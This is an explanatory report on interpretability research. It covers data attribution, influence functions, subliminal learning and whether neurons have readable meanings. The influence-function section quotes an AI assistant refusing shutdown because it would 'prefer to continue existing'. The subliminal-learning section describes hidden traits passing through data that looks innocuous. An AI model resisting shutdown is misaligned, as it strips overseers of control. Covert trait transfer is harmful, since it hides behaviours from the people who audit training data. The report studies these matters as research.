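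These dates don't explain how training produced the ability. If one part always appears before another, the later part may depend on it, or may simply take longer to form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) began to explain how induction heads form. They proved that in a simplified transformer, the weights can move in only 19 independent directions during training, and found in experiments that three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the input length, so for long inputs, doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Researchers can make this prediction before training starts and then test it, but so far it applies only to a model built for a single minimal task.

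## Can an output be traced back to the training data?

Checkpoints can show when a model learned something, but not which documents it learned from. Tracing an answer back to the training data can mean finding similar text in the data, which computers can now do in seconds. It can also mean finding which examples made the model give that answer, which is much harder and depends on what the model would have said without them.

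### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace is a search tool for the fully open OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For one OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

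It is this fast because the team sorted the data in advance. Their index lists every position in the training text, ordered by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary orders words. To find the longest match starting at a given point in an answer, the program looks up where the text from that point on would fall in the index. The best match is always next to that place, so a single lookup finds it, and the program can check every starting point at once. It then keeps the matches with the longest and rarest wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole conversation.

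In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. A user can open these pages and judge whether to trust them. In another example, a step in the model's solution to a competition maths problem appeared verbatim in the data from the last stage of training.

A match doesn't show that a document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model might have learned the fact about the Space Needle from hundreds of other pages that word it differently, and might have written the same sentence without the pages OLMoTrace found. The search also misses sources that the model reworded. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code, renaming the variables broke the matches into short, common fragments. In passages longer than 15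 tokens, the true source then often failed to rank first.

### Leaving one example out

To find out whether an example mattered, we could train the model again without it and compare. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, define the influence of a training example *z* on a test example this way:

influence of *z* = loss on the test example after training without *z* − loss after training with *z*

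Everything else stays the same, including the initial weights. If the influence is positive, *z* helped the model with that test example.

For the OLMo model above, doing this for every document would take 3.2 billion training runs. Even those runs wouldn't be enough. If two documents state the same fact, the model may still learn it unless both are removed, so documents would also have to be removed in groups, and there are far too many possible groups to test.

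### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, use gradients from the finished model to estimate what retraining would do. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all *N* examples. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Removing *z* subtracts 1/*N* of its loss from the average. The gradient at the old weights is now −(1/*N*) × ∇L(*z*), where ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*.
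3. The weights have to move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature *H*, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Dividing by the curvature gives a move of about (1/*N*) × *H*⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*).
4. Let *f* be the output we want to explain and ∇*f* be how steeply it changes with the weights. Multiplying the move by ∇*f* gives the estimated change in the output:

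change in *f* when *z* is removed ≈ (1/*N*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

In a network with many weights, ∇*f* and ∇L(*z*) are lists with one number per weight. *H* is a table with a row and a column for each weight, *H*⁻¹ is its inverse, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

K and Søgaard illustrate this with four chairs, which weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. A model with one parameter, *w*, predicts a chair's height in centimetres as *w* times its mass in kilograms, and its loss is the squared error. The best value of *w* for all four chairs is 10.36, so the model predicts a height of 103.6 cm for a 10 kg chair. Without the 3 kg chair, the best *w* is exactly 10 and the prediction is 100 cm.

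The formula gets close to this without retraining. The model predicts a height of 31.07 cm for the small chair, so the gradient of the loss on that chair is 2 × 3 × (31.07 − 60) = −173.6. The curvature is the average of 2 × mass² over the four chairs, which is 126.25. The estimated change in *w* is therefore ¼ × (−173.6) / 126.25 = −0.34. For the 10 kg chair, ∇*f* is 10, so its predicted height drops by 3.4 cm to about 100.2 cm.

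If we remove the three large chairs instead, the formula gives *w* = 10.7, but retraining on the small chair alone gives 20. The formula assumes the curvature stays the same, so it works only for small changes to the data.

For a network with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion billion entries, too many to store, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Influence in large language models

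Before 2023, researchers had used influence functions on networks with up to about 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a faster approximation of the curvature to study language models with up to 52 billion weights.

In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages merely shared words with this answer. One, about the Church of England in the American colonies, contained the word "existing". In the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. These passages shared few words with the answer but resembled it in theme.

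Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that typical answers aren't copied from a handful of documents. Surprisingly, a passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

They searched only part of the pretraining data and covered only some of the model's layers. The shutdown answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated influence for the pretrained model, so they couldn't tell what fine-tuning had contributed. It was already doubtful whether influence functions predict the effect of retraining at all.

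### What do influence functions estimate?

For simple models like the one for the chairs, estimates from influence functions agree well with the results of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is also true of neural networks in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They removed 20 training examples one at a time and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the actual changes. The table gives the correlations for five networks trained on handwritten digits, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

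| Network | Retraining from the original initial weights | Further training from the finished weights | A small adjustment to the finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 examples, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the difference between the last column and the others is clear. The adjustment in the last column makes the finished network worse on *z* while keeping its weights and predictions on the training data close to what they were. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the effect of this adjustment, although this isn't the effect people usually think they are estimating.

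Part of the mismatch arises because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before the network reaches one. The adjustment can still help to find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't establish that the model would have answered differently if its developers had left out a particular document.

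Retraining doesn't give a stable answer either. K and Søgaard trained small networks on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1 and computed influence by leaving examples out and retraining. The correlation of the scores was only 0.04 between networks with different initial weights, 0.11 when the order of the data changed, and 0.15 when the batch size changed. The networks were 95 to 100 per cent accurate, so removing one image probably had little effect, and some of these differences may be noise. But Søgaard gives a more fundamental reason in his later paper on opacity. How much an example changes the weights depends on how wrong the network currently is about it, and two networks get different things wrong during training.

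K and Søgaard recommend averaging influence over many states of the model, which makes the scores much more stable. The average is useful for cleaning a dataset, where the concern is any model that might be trained on it, but less useful for finding out why one particular model gave an answer.

Influence may also be more stable for broad categories of data than for single examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found broadly similar patterns across Pythia models with different seeds, except for one whose training had failed. It also suggests that data order may matter slightly more than the initial weights, but this comparison is doubtful. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released models meant to differ only in their initial weights were not initialized with different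 seeds.

### Replaying the training run

When training is random, retraining gives a different model even with the same data, so nobody can say exactly how the model would have differed without a particular example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness. Differences between runs can then come only from the data.

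A method called MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly for the whole training run. It starts with the finished weights and works out how a small change in each would affect the output. Then it goes backward through the training steps. At each step, it calculates how the output would have changed if an example in that batch had counted slightly more or less, or if the weights had been slightly different before the step. Adding up an example's effects over all the steps gives its influence. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the method stores some and recomputes the others, which works only if a rerun gives the same weights.

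To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1 per cent of the training data and retrained. For a small image network, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, as in the example with the three large chairs.

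Explaining one output this accurately takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each further output takes as much again. This meant 15 minutes on one GPU for the image network, but explaining a single answer from a leading language model would take as much compute as several complete training runs. With Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom covered only a fine-tuning stage, so their result doesn't show which pretraining documents mattered.

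MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in how much an example counts has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard training methods aren't smooth. One solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis there, but this leaves out the data from those steps. Starting later fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that training is most sensitive at the beginning.

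Even so, MAGIC shows that exact reproducibility can help explain a model, because it lets researchers ask how one change to the data would have affected that particular model.

### Tests with invented facts

Researchers are still working on methods that need less compute, such as the one in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). They also need ways to test methods on models that take too much compute to retrain hundreds of times. One approach is to teach a model invented facts that appear nowhere else. For *DataDignity* (2026), researchers further trained nine open-weight models on fabricated encyclopedia articles, then tested whether attribution methods could match the models' answers to the right articles. The benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also uses invented facts and changes one property of the data at a time.

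If a fact is invented, researchers know the model must have learned it from the documents that state it. But finding one of those documents doesn't show that the answer depended on it. If ten documents state the fact, each is a correct search result, yet removing any one from the training data might not change the answer.

Measuring a document's influence also doesn't reveal what the model learned from it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of attribution is explanation, since the examples that influenced a model most aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. To get an explanation, someone has to look at the influential examples and work out what they have in common, which is sometimes impossible.

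### Learning a preference from numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

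The standard setup uses 10,000 lists and 50 test questions, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). In Nief and colleagues' experiments with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent with the model's standard opening instruction, and to as much as 97.9 per cent with one that called the model ChatGPT. The effect was fragile, and the share was only about 13 per cent when they trained the student with the standard instruction but removed it for the test. Other traits can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on unrelated data.

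Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same base model for the preference to transfer. In their theory, the teacher is the base model with a slight change that affects all its outputs, including the numbers. If the student starts with the same weights and learns to imitate those numbers, gradient descent tends to move its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too. A student with different initial weights can learn to produce the same numbers through different changes, which needn't affect which animal it prefers.

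Newer results suggest that a shared base makes a big difference but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues used small Pythia models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student had the same base, 97 per cent of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When their initial weights and data order differed, the share was 19 per cent and the median increase was 0.8 points.

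Researchers also disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they adjusted all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it when they adjusted all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

Searching the student's training data for "cat" would find nothing. Retraining without the number lists would show that they caused the preference, so a good attribution method could in principle identify them. But someone who read the lists would see only numbers.

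Researchers have partly explained the signal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of it to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. When Tang and colleagues kept only how often each number occurred, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Both analyses relied on knowledge of the teacher, which someone with only the published data lacks. Developers often train models on text that other models have written. To find out what a model learned from such text, outsiders may need the model that wrote it as well as the text itself.

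## Do the parts inside a network have meanings people can read?

Even when people can't trace an answer back to the training data, they can examine the network that produced it. For any input, they can list the neurons that fired, meaning those with activations well away from zero. If every neuron had a single meaning, such as "dog" or "French text", this list would be a readable summary of what the network had detected.

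Researchers find out what a neuron responds to by running many inputs through the network and collecting the ones that make it fire most strongly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When it fired, the picture could show a cat or a car. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several things that look unrelated to people. Many neurons in the later layers also seemed polysemantic, so researchers began to doubt that neurons were the right parts of a network to interpret.

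### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. If each neuron stood for one concept, 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. Patterns across several neurons allow many more. For example, two neurons can represent five features:

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
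| dog | 1 | 0 |
| rain | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| violin | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tuesday | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| cheese | 0.31 | −0.95 |

On a graph, the five patterns are the corners of a regular pentagon. Later neurons can score a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. When only "dog" is present, the activations are 1 and 0, so dog scores 1, rain and cheese score 0.31, and violin and Tuesday score −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each score and applying ReLU leaves only dog above zero.

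This can go wrong when two features occur together. If a text is about a dog and a violin, the activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59. Dog and violin then score only 0.19 each, while rain, which isn't in the text, scores 0.62. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. If each of the five features occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.1 per cent of inputs. That figure rises to 81 per cent if each feature occurs in half of all inputs.

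Neuron A responds to dog, rain and cheese only because the network has fewer neurons than features. Another arrangement of the five features would have worked equally well, so we can't learn anything about dogs or cheese from the grouping. This is why superposition makes it hard to understand a network by examining its individual neurons.

But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. Suppose a network has just two features, and dog gives its two neurons activations of 0.71 and 0.71, while rain gives 0.71 and −0.71. Neuron A responds to both features, yet later neurons can separate them perfectly because the dot product of the two patterns is zero. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the network may also be using a concept the observer doesn't know. If a neuron tracked entropy, a researcher who had never studied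 thermodynamics might see only a jumble of examples.

Experiments with small artificial networks suggested that the most common and important features get their own neurons, while rarer ones share neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for this pattern in real language models and found clear examples of both dedicated and shared neurons.

### Separating the features again

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can read them. The sparse autoencoder, which crosscoders extend to several checkpoints, is a second network trained to do this. It has two steps, where *x* is the list of activations and *f* is a list of feature strengths:

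*f* = ReLU(*E* × *x* + *b*)

rewritten *x* = *D* × *f* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are biases. The list *f* is usually much longer than *x*, and each column of *D* is the pattern for one feature. Gradient descent adjusts all four to reduce this loss, while the original network stays the same:

loss = (sum of squared differences between *x* and rewritten *x*) + λ × (sum of the strengths in *f*)

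The first part rewards accuracy, while the second penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the size of the penalty. In the pentagon example, the activations 1 and 0 could come from dog with a strength of 1, or from rain and cheese with a strength of 1.62 each. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is λ for dog and 3.24λ for rain and cheese, so training favours dog. Researchers also have to limit the size of the numbers in each column of *D*, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the patterns huge.

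Features come out of training without labels. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a label for it.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used this method on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* summarises the work. When a rater tried to interpret individual neurons, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. The learned features looked much more coherent, and one seemed to represent God.

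In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in public use. The features ranged from immunology and coding errors to deception and the Golden Gate Bridge (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). The researchers also artificially strengthened some features. When they strengthened the bridge feature, Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asked. This showed that the feature affected the output, which researchers can't tell from a list of matching passages.

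InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at particular angles, but researchers had found gaps in the range of angles covered. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that filled some of these gaps and to split several polysemantic neurons into simpler parts (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*).

Enthusiasm then faded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different features from the same model, and practical tools built on those features generally did no better than simpler methods. A feature labelled "God" might turn out to fire on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion. A sparse autoencoder is also only an approximation, so a mistaken interpretation may come from the autoencoder rather than the network being studied.

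### "Neural networks are already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He rejects the superposition account, which he had helped to popularise, and now thinks most neurons have meanings that people can recognise with better tools and more careful attention. He calls the piece an informal research essay and a working hypothesis.

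Cammarata works for Goodfire, an American company that sells interpretability tools and so benefits if networks turn out to be readable. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata is also criticising his own best-known results, which is some reason to take him seriously.

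His main example is the cat-and-car neuron. After seeing the images that activate it hundreds of times, he spent a few seconds asking what they had in common and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The flames and the pool table are the best evidence for the V shape, because no one would expect a neuron for cats and cars to fire for them.

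Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron simply detects V shapes, and closer to the original description. But on his account the neuron still groups cats and cars for a reason, which superposition doesn't require.

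Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition in 2020. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and the researchers thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now says no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

InceptionV1's last layer was hard to read, but he attributes this to its architecture. When he retrained the network with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were common, neurons in the smaller networks should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where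 a larger one had several. These experiments are more informative than another reading of one old neuron, though they depend on his judgement of what counts as easy to interpret.

### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still look mixed. On this account, a neuron starts with one meaning, gains related meanings during training, and can then gain others related to those. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron fire for "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" would probably think the combination was arbitrary unless they knew about "diy".

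Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron look unrelated only because the observer can't read some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who collected reactions to the essay, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, and found that they contained "pr" words too.

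These cases are convincing, but they differ. The "pr" neuron has one meaning that was hard to see, while the "iy" neuron has several, and its history explains how they came together. Even someone who knows that history can't tell which meaning applies just from seeing that the neuron fired.

### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

Much of the excitement came from comparing two figures. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted at most 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job and another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs. He didn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

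A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron can fire. In models like Qwen3, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and multiplies them after passing *g* through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

If *g* is 5, SiLU leaves it at almost 5. Multiplying by *u* then gives an activation of about 10 if *u* is 2 and about −10 if *u* is −2. The neuron adds its fixed output pattern to the network's running calculation when the activation is positive and subtracts it when negative. A neuron that fires positively for chess and negatively for soup therefore has two poles with one job each. If 90 per cent of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one job in only 81 per cent of neurons, and even in those neurons the two jobs could be unrelated.

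The other numbers also measure different things, as the table shows.

| Count | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | neurons whose written explanation scored at least 0.8 | over 1,000, or about 0.3% |
| The same project's most generous measure | GPT-2 XL | neurons judged interpretable | about 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, a random sample of 500 | neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
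| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | poles with one main job | about 90% |

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict when the neuron would fire. The score measured how well those predictions matched the neuron's actual firing. A low score could mean that the neuron was messy or that GPT-4 had described it badly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledged that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. The newer audits tested whether a neuron's uses belong together, which is an easier standard to meet. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but also warns that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison.

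The GPT-2 XL audit reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* at least uses the same model. Its sample of 500 neurons gives a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from a different definition.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number of meanings found in a neuron depends heavily on the activation threshold. A neuron that fires most strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so including weaker activations adds meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that divides neurons more finely, splitting each one's behaviour into clusters, such as cause and effect in one and the use of prepositions in another. One version produced about five clusters per neuron in a layer of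 Llama 3.1 8B. The same neuron could have five clusters by this method and one main job by Cammarata's.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition in a circle and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also raises this as his main objection. According to IBTimes UK, he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

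### What a neuron does with its output

The technical paper that Goodfire had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model from the same family, and partly answer Nanda's objection by changing the question. They trace which earlier parts of the network make a neuron fire and which later parts use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look similar. They then group the cases that work the same way into "modes". One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

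Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. But Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious claim than the earlier essay's title.

To test whether weak activations matter, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2, for example, the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6 per cent. So the model's predictions depend mostly on strong neuron activations, which are also the ones people can describe best. The average loss could still hide larger effects on rare inputs.

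Then they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Predicting when the neuron fires.** A second model used the description to pick out passages where the neuron fires from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's topic.
- **Replacing the neuron.** Activations predicted from the description undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone. This is harder, but the test covered only cases where the neuron fires strongly.
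- **Making the neuron fire.** The descriptions were good enough for a model to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A description that passes these tests is better evidence than a label that only sounds right. But the company that made the original claim also produced these results.

Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons can describe a model's computation as compactly as features from a sparse autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises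 the score of "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron hadn't mentioned the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the John neuron shows why Nanda and Cammarata can disagree about the same evidence. It has one effect on the output, but the two Johns have nothing else in common. Someone predicting the next word can say that the neuron means "John", but would have to look at other neurons to tell whether the model is processing a question about religion or about hacking.

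### Splitting the weights instead

Neurons and learned features both describe activations. Some researchers instead split up the weights, looking for simple pieces that add up to the original network. Suppose a layer turns two inputs, *a* and *b*, into two outputs:

output 1 = 3*a* + *b*

output 2 = *a* + 3*b*

We can divide this layer into two pieces. One adds 2 × (*a* + *b*) to both outputs. The other adds *a* − *b* to output 1 and subtracts it from output 2. The two pieces sum to exactly the original layer. When *a* and *b* are equal, the second piece contributes nothing, so we can leave it out of an explanation of that input. There are many ways to divide a layer, and the methods look for one in which only a few pieces contribute to the output for each input.

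This is useful for attention layers, where much of the computation doesn't pass through neurons of the kind Cammarata studied. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's technology chief Dan Balsam predicted that researchers would use different units for different parts of a model. He considers the neurons fairly tractable already and favours weight decomposition for attention. For the running calculation that connects the layers, he expects methods that find small groups of dimensions. In one vision model, for example, "rabbit" is represented by a few dimensions rather than a single direction, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

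So even at the company behind the claim that networks are already clean, researchers don't expect to read everything from neurons.

### What a readable vocabulary gives

Readable neurons are already useful without a full explanation of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers also compared a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning and found neurons behind hidden behaviours, including traits from subliminal learning. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

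Showing that nothing has been missed is much harder. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but it illustrates the real problem that neurons could have a meaning together that they don't have alone. A dictionary with one entry for each neuron in GPT-2 XL would have 307,200 entries, while covering every pair of neurons would take about 47 billion more.

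Cammarata expects the task to get easier as researchers fill in more of the network, because each neuron they understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls it highly speculative that understanding the neurons could be most of what people need. But knowing what every neuron means wouldn't be enough. In the earlier network for "exclusive or", changing one output weight made it compute ordinary "or", although both hidden neurons kept the same meanings.

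## Can a single output be explained from the model's internal computation?

Explaining one output should be easier than explaining a whole network, since we only need to know how the parts that mattered for this input produced the answer. Some kinds of explanation tell us much more than others. The simplest score each word or pixel of the input by its estimated effect on the answer. Others identify the places inside the network that affected the answer. The most ambitious describe a chain of steps from input to output, which researchers can test by changing one step.

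### Scoring the input

The gradient calculation used in training can also show how an output would change with each part of the input. For a photograph that a network has labelled "dog", it gives a number for every pixel, and software can display these numbers as a heat map.

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. The first neuron in this report, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 4, outputs 0 for the inputs 2 and 6. Changing either input slightly leaves the output at 0, so both gradients are zero. But if the second input drops from 6 to 3, the output rises to 2.

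SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, adds and removes whole inputs instead. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. An input's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the output, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose a model scores film reviews, with positive numbers for praise, and one review reads "not bad".

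| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | 1 |

Adding "not" first changes the score by −1, and adding "bad" then changes it by +2. Adding "bad" first changes the score by −3, and adding "not" then changes it by +4. The average change over the two orders is 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad", which add up to the review's score of 1.

So "bad" gets a negative value, even though removing it from this review would lower the score from 1 to −1. The calculation is correct, but it mixes the effect of "bad" in this review with its effect when "not" is absent. Longer texts also require a lot of computation. Twenty words have over a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

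The exclusive-or network shows a more basic limit. When we compare the inputs 1 and 1 with 0 and 0, each input raises the output by 1 if we add it first and lowers it by 1 if we add it second. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, although changing either input would change the answer. Because we calculate these values from only the four rows of the table, the other exclusive-or network gets the same ones, even though it behaves differently for inputs like 2 and 1. Shapley values can help show which inputs a model depends on, but they don't describe how it uses them.

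### Copying activations between runs

Researchers can examine a network's internal computation with activation patching, in which they run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. In the first exclusive-or network, the inputs 1 and 1 give h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and an output of 0. The inputs 1 and 0 give h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and an output of 1. If we copy h2 = 0 from the second run into the first, the output rises from 0 to 2, so h2 was lowering the output. We could not have learned this from the Shapley values. But no input gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 together, so a patch can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own.

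Researchers might run a language model on two prompts, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "the capital of the state containing Oakland is", then copy the activations at one layer and position from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the copied activations contained information that distinguishes the two answers.

Finding the parts of the computation that affect an output requires testing many candidates. A ten-token prompt in a 40-layer network has 400 combinations of layer and position, and each layer has many attention heads and neurons. Programs can automate the search, but *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes existing programs as often slow and prone to approximation errors. Its method replaces patching with equations that separate each part's contribution,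 down to single attention heads at particular positions.

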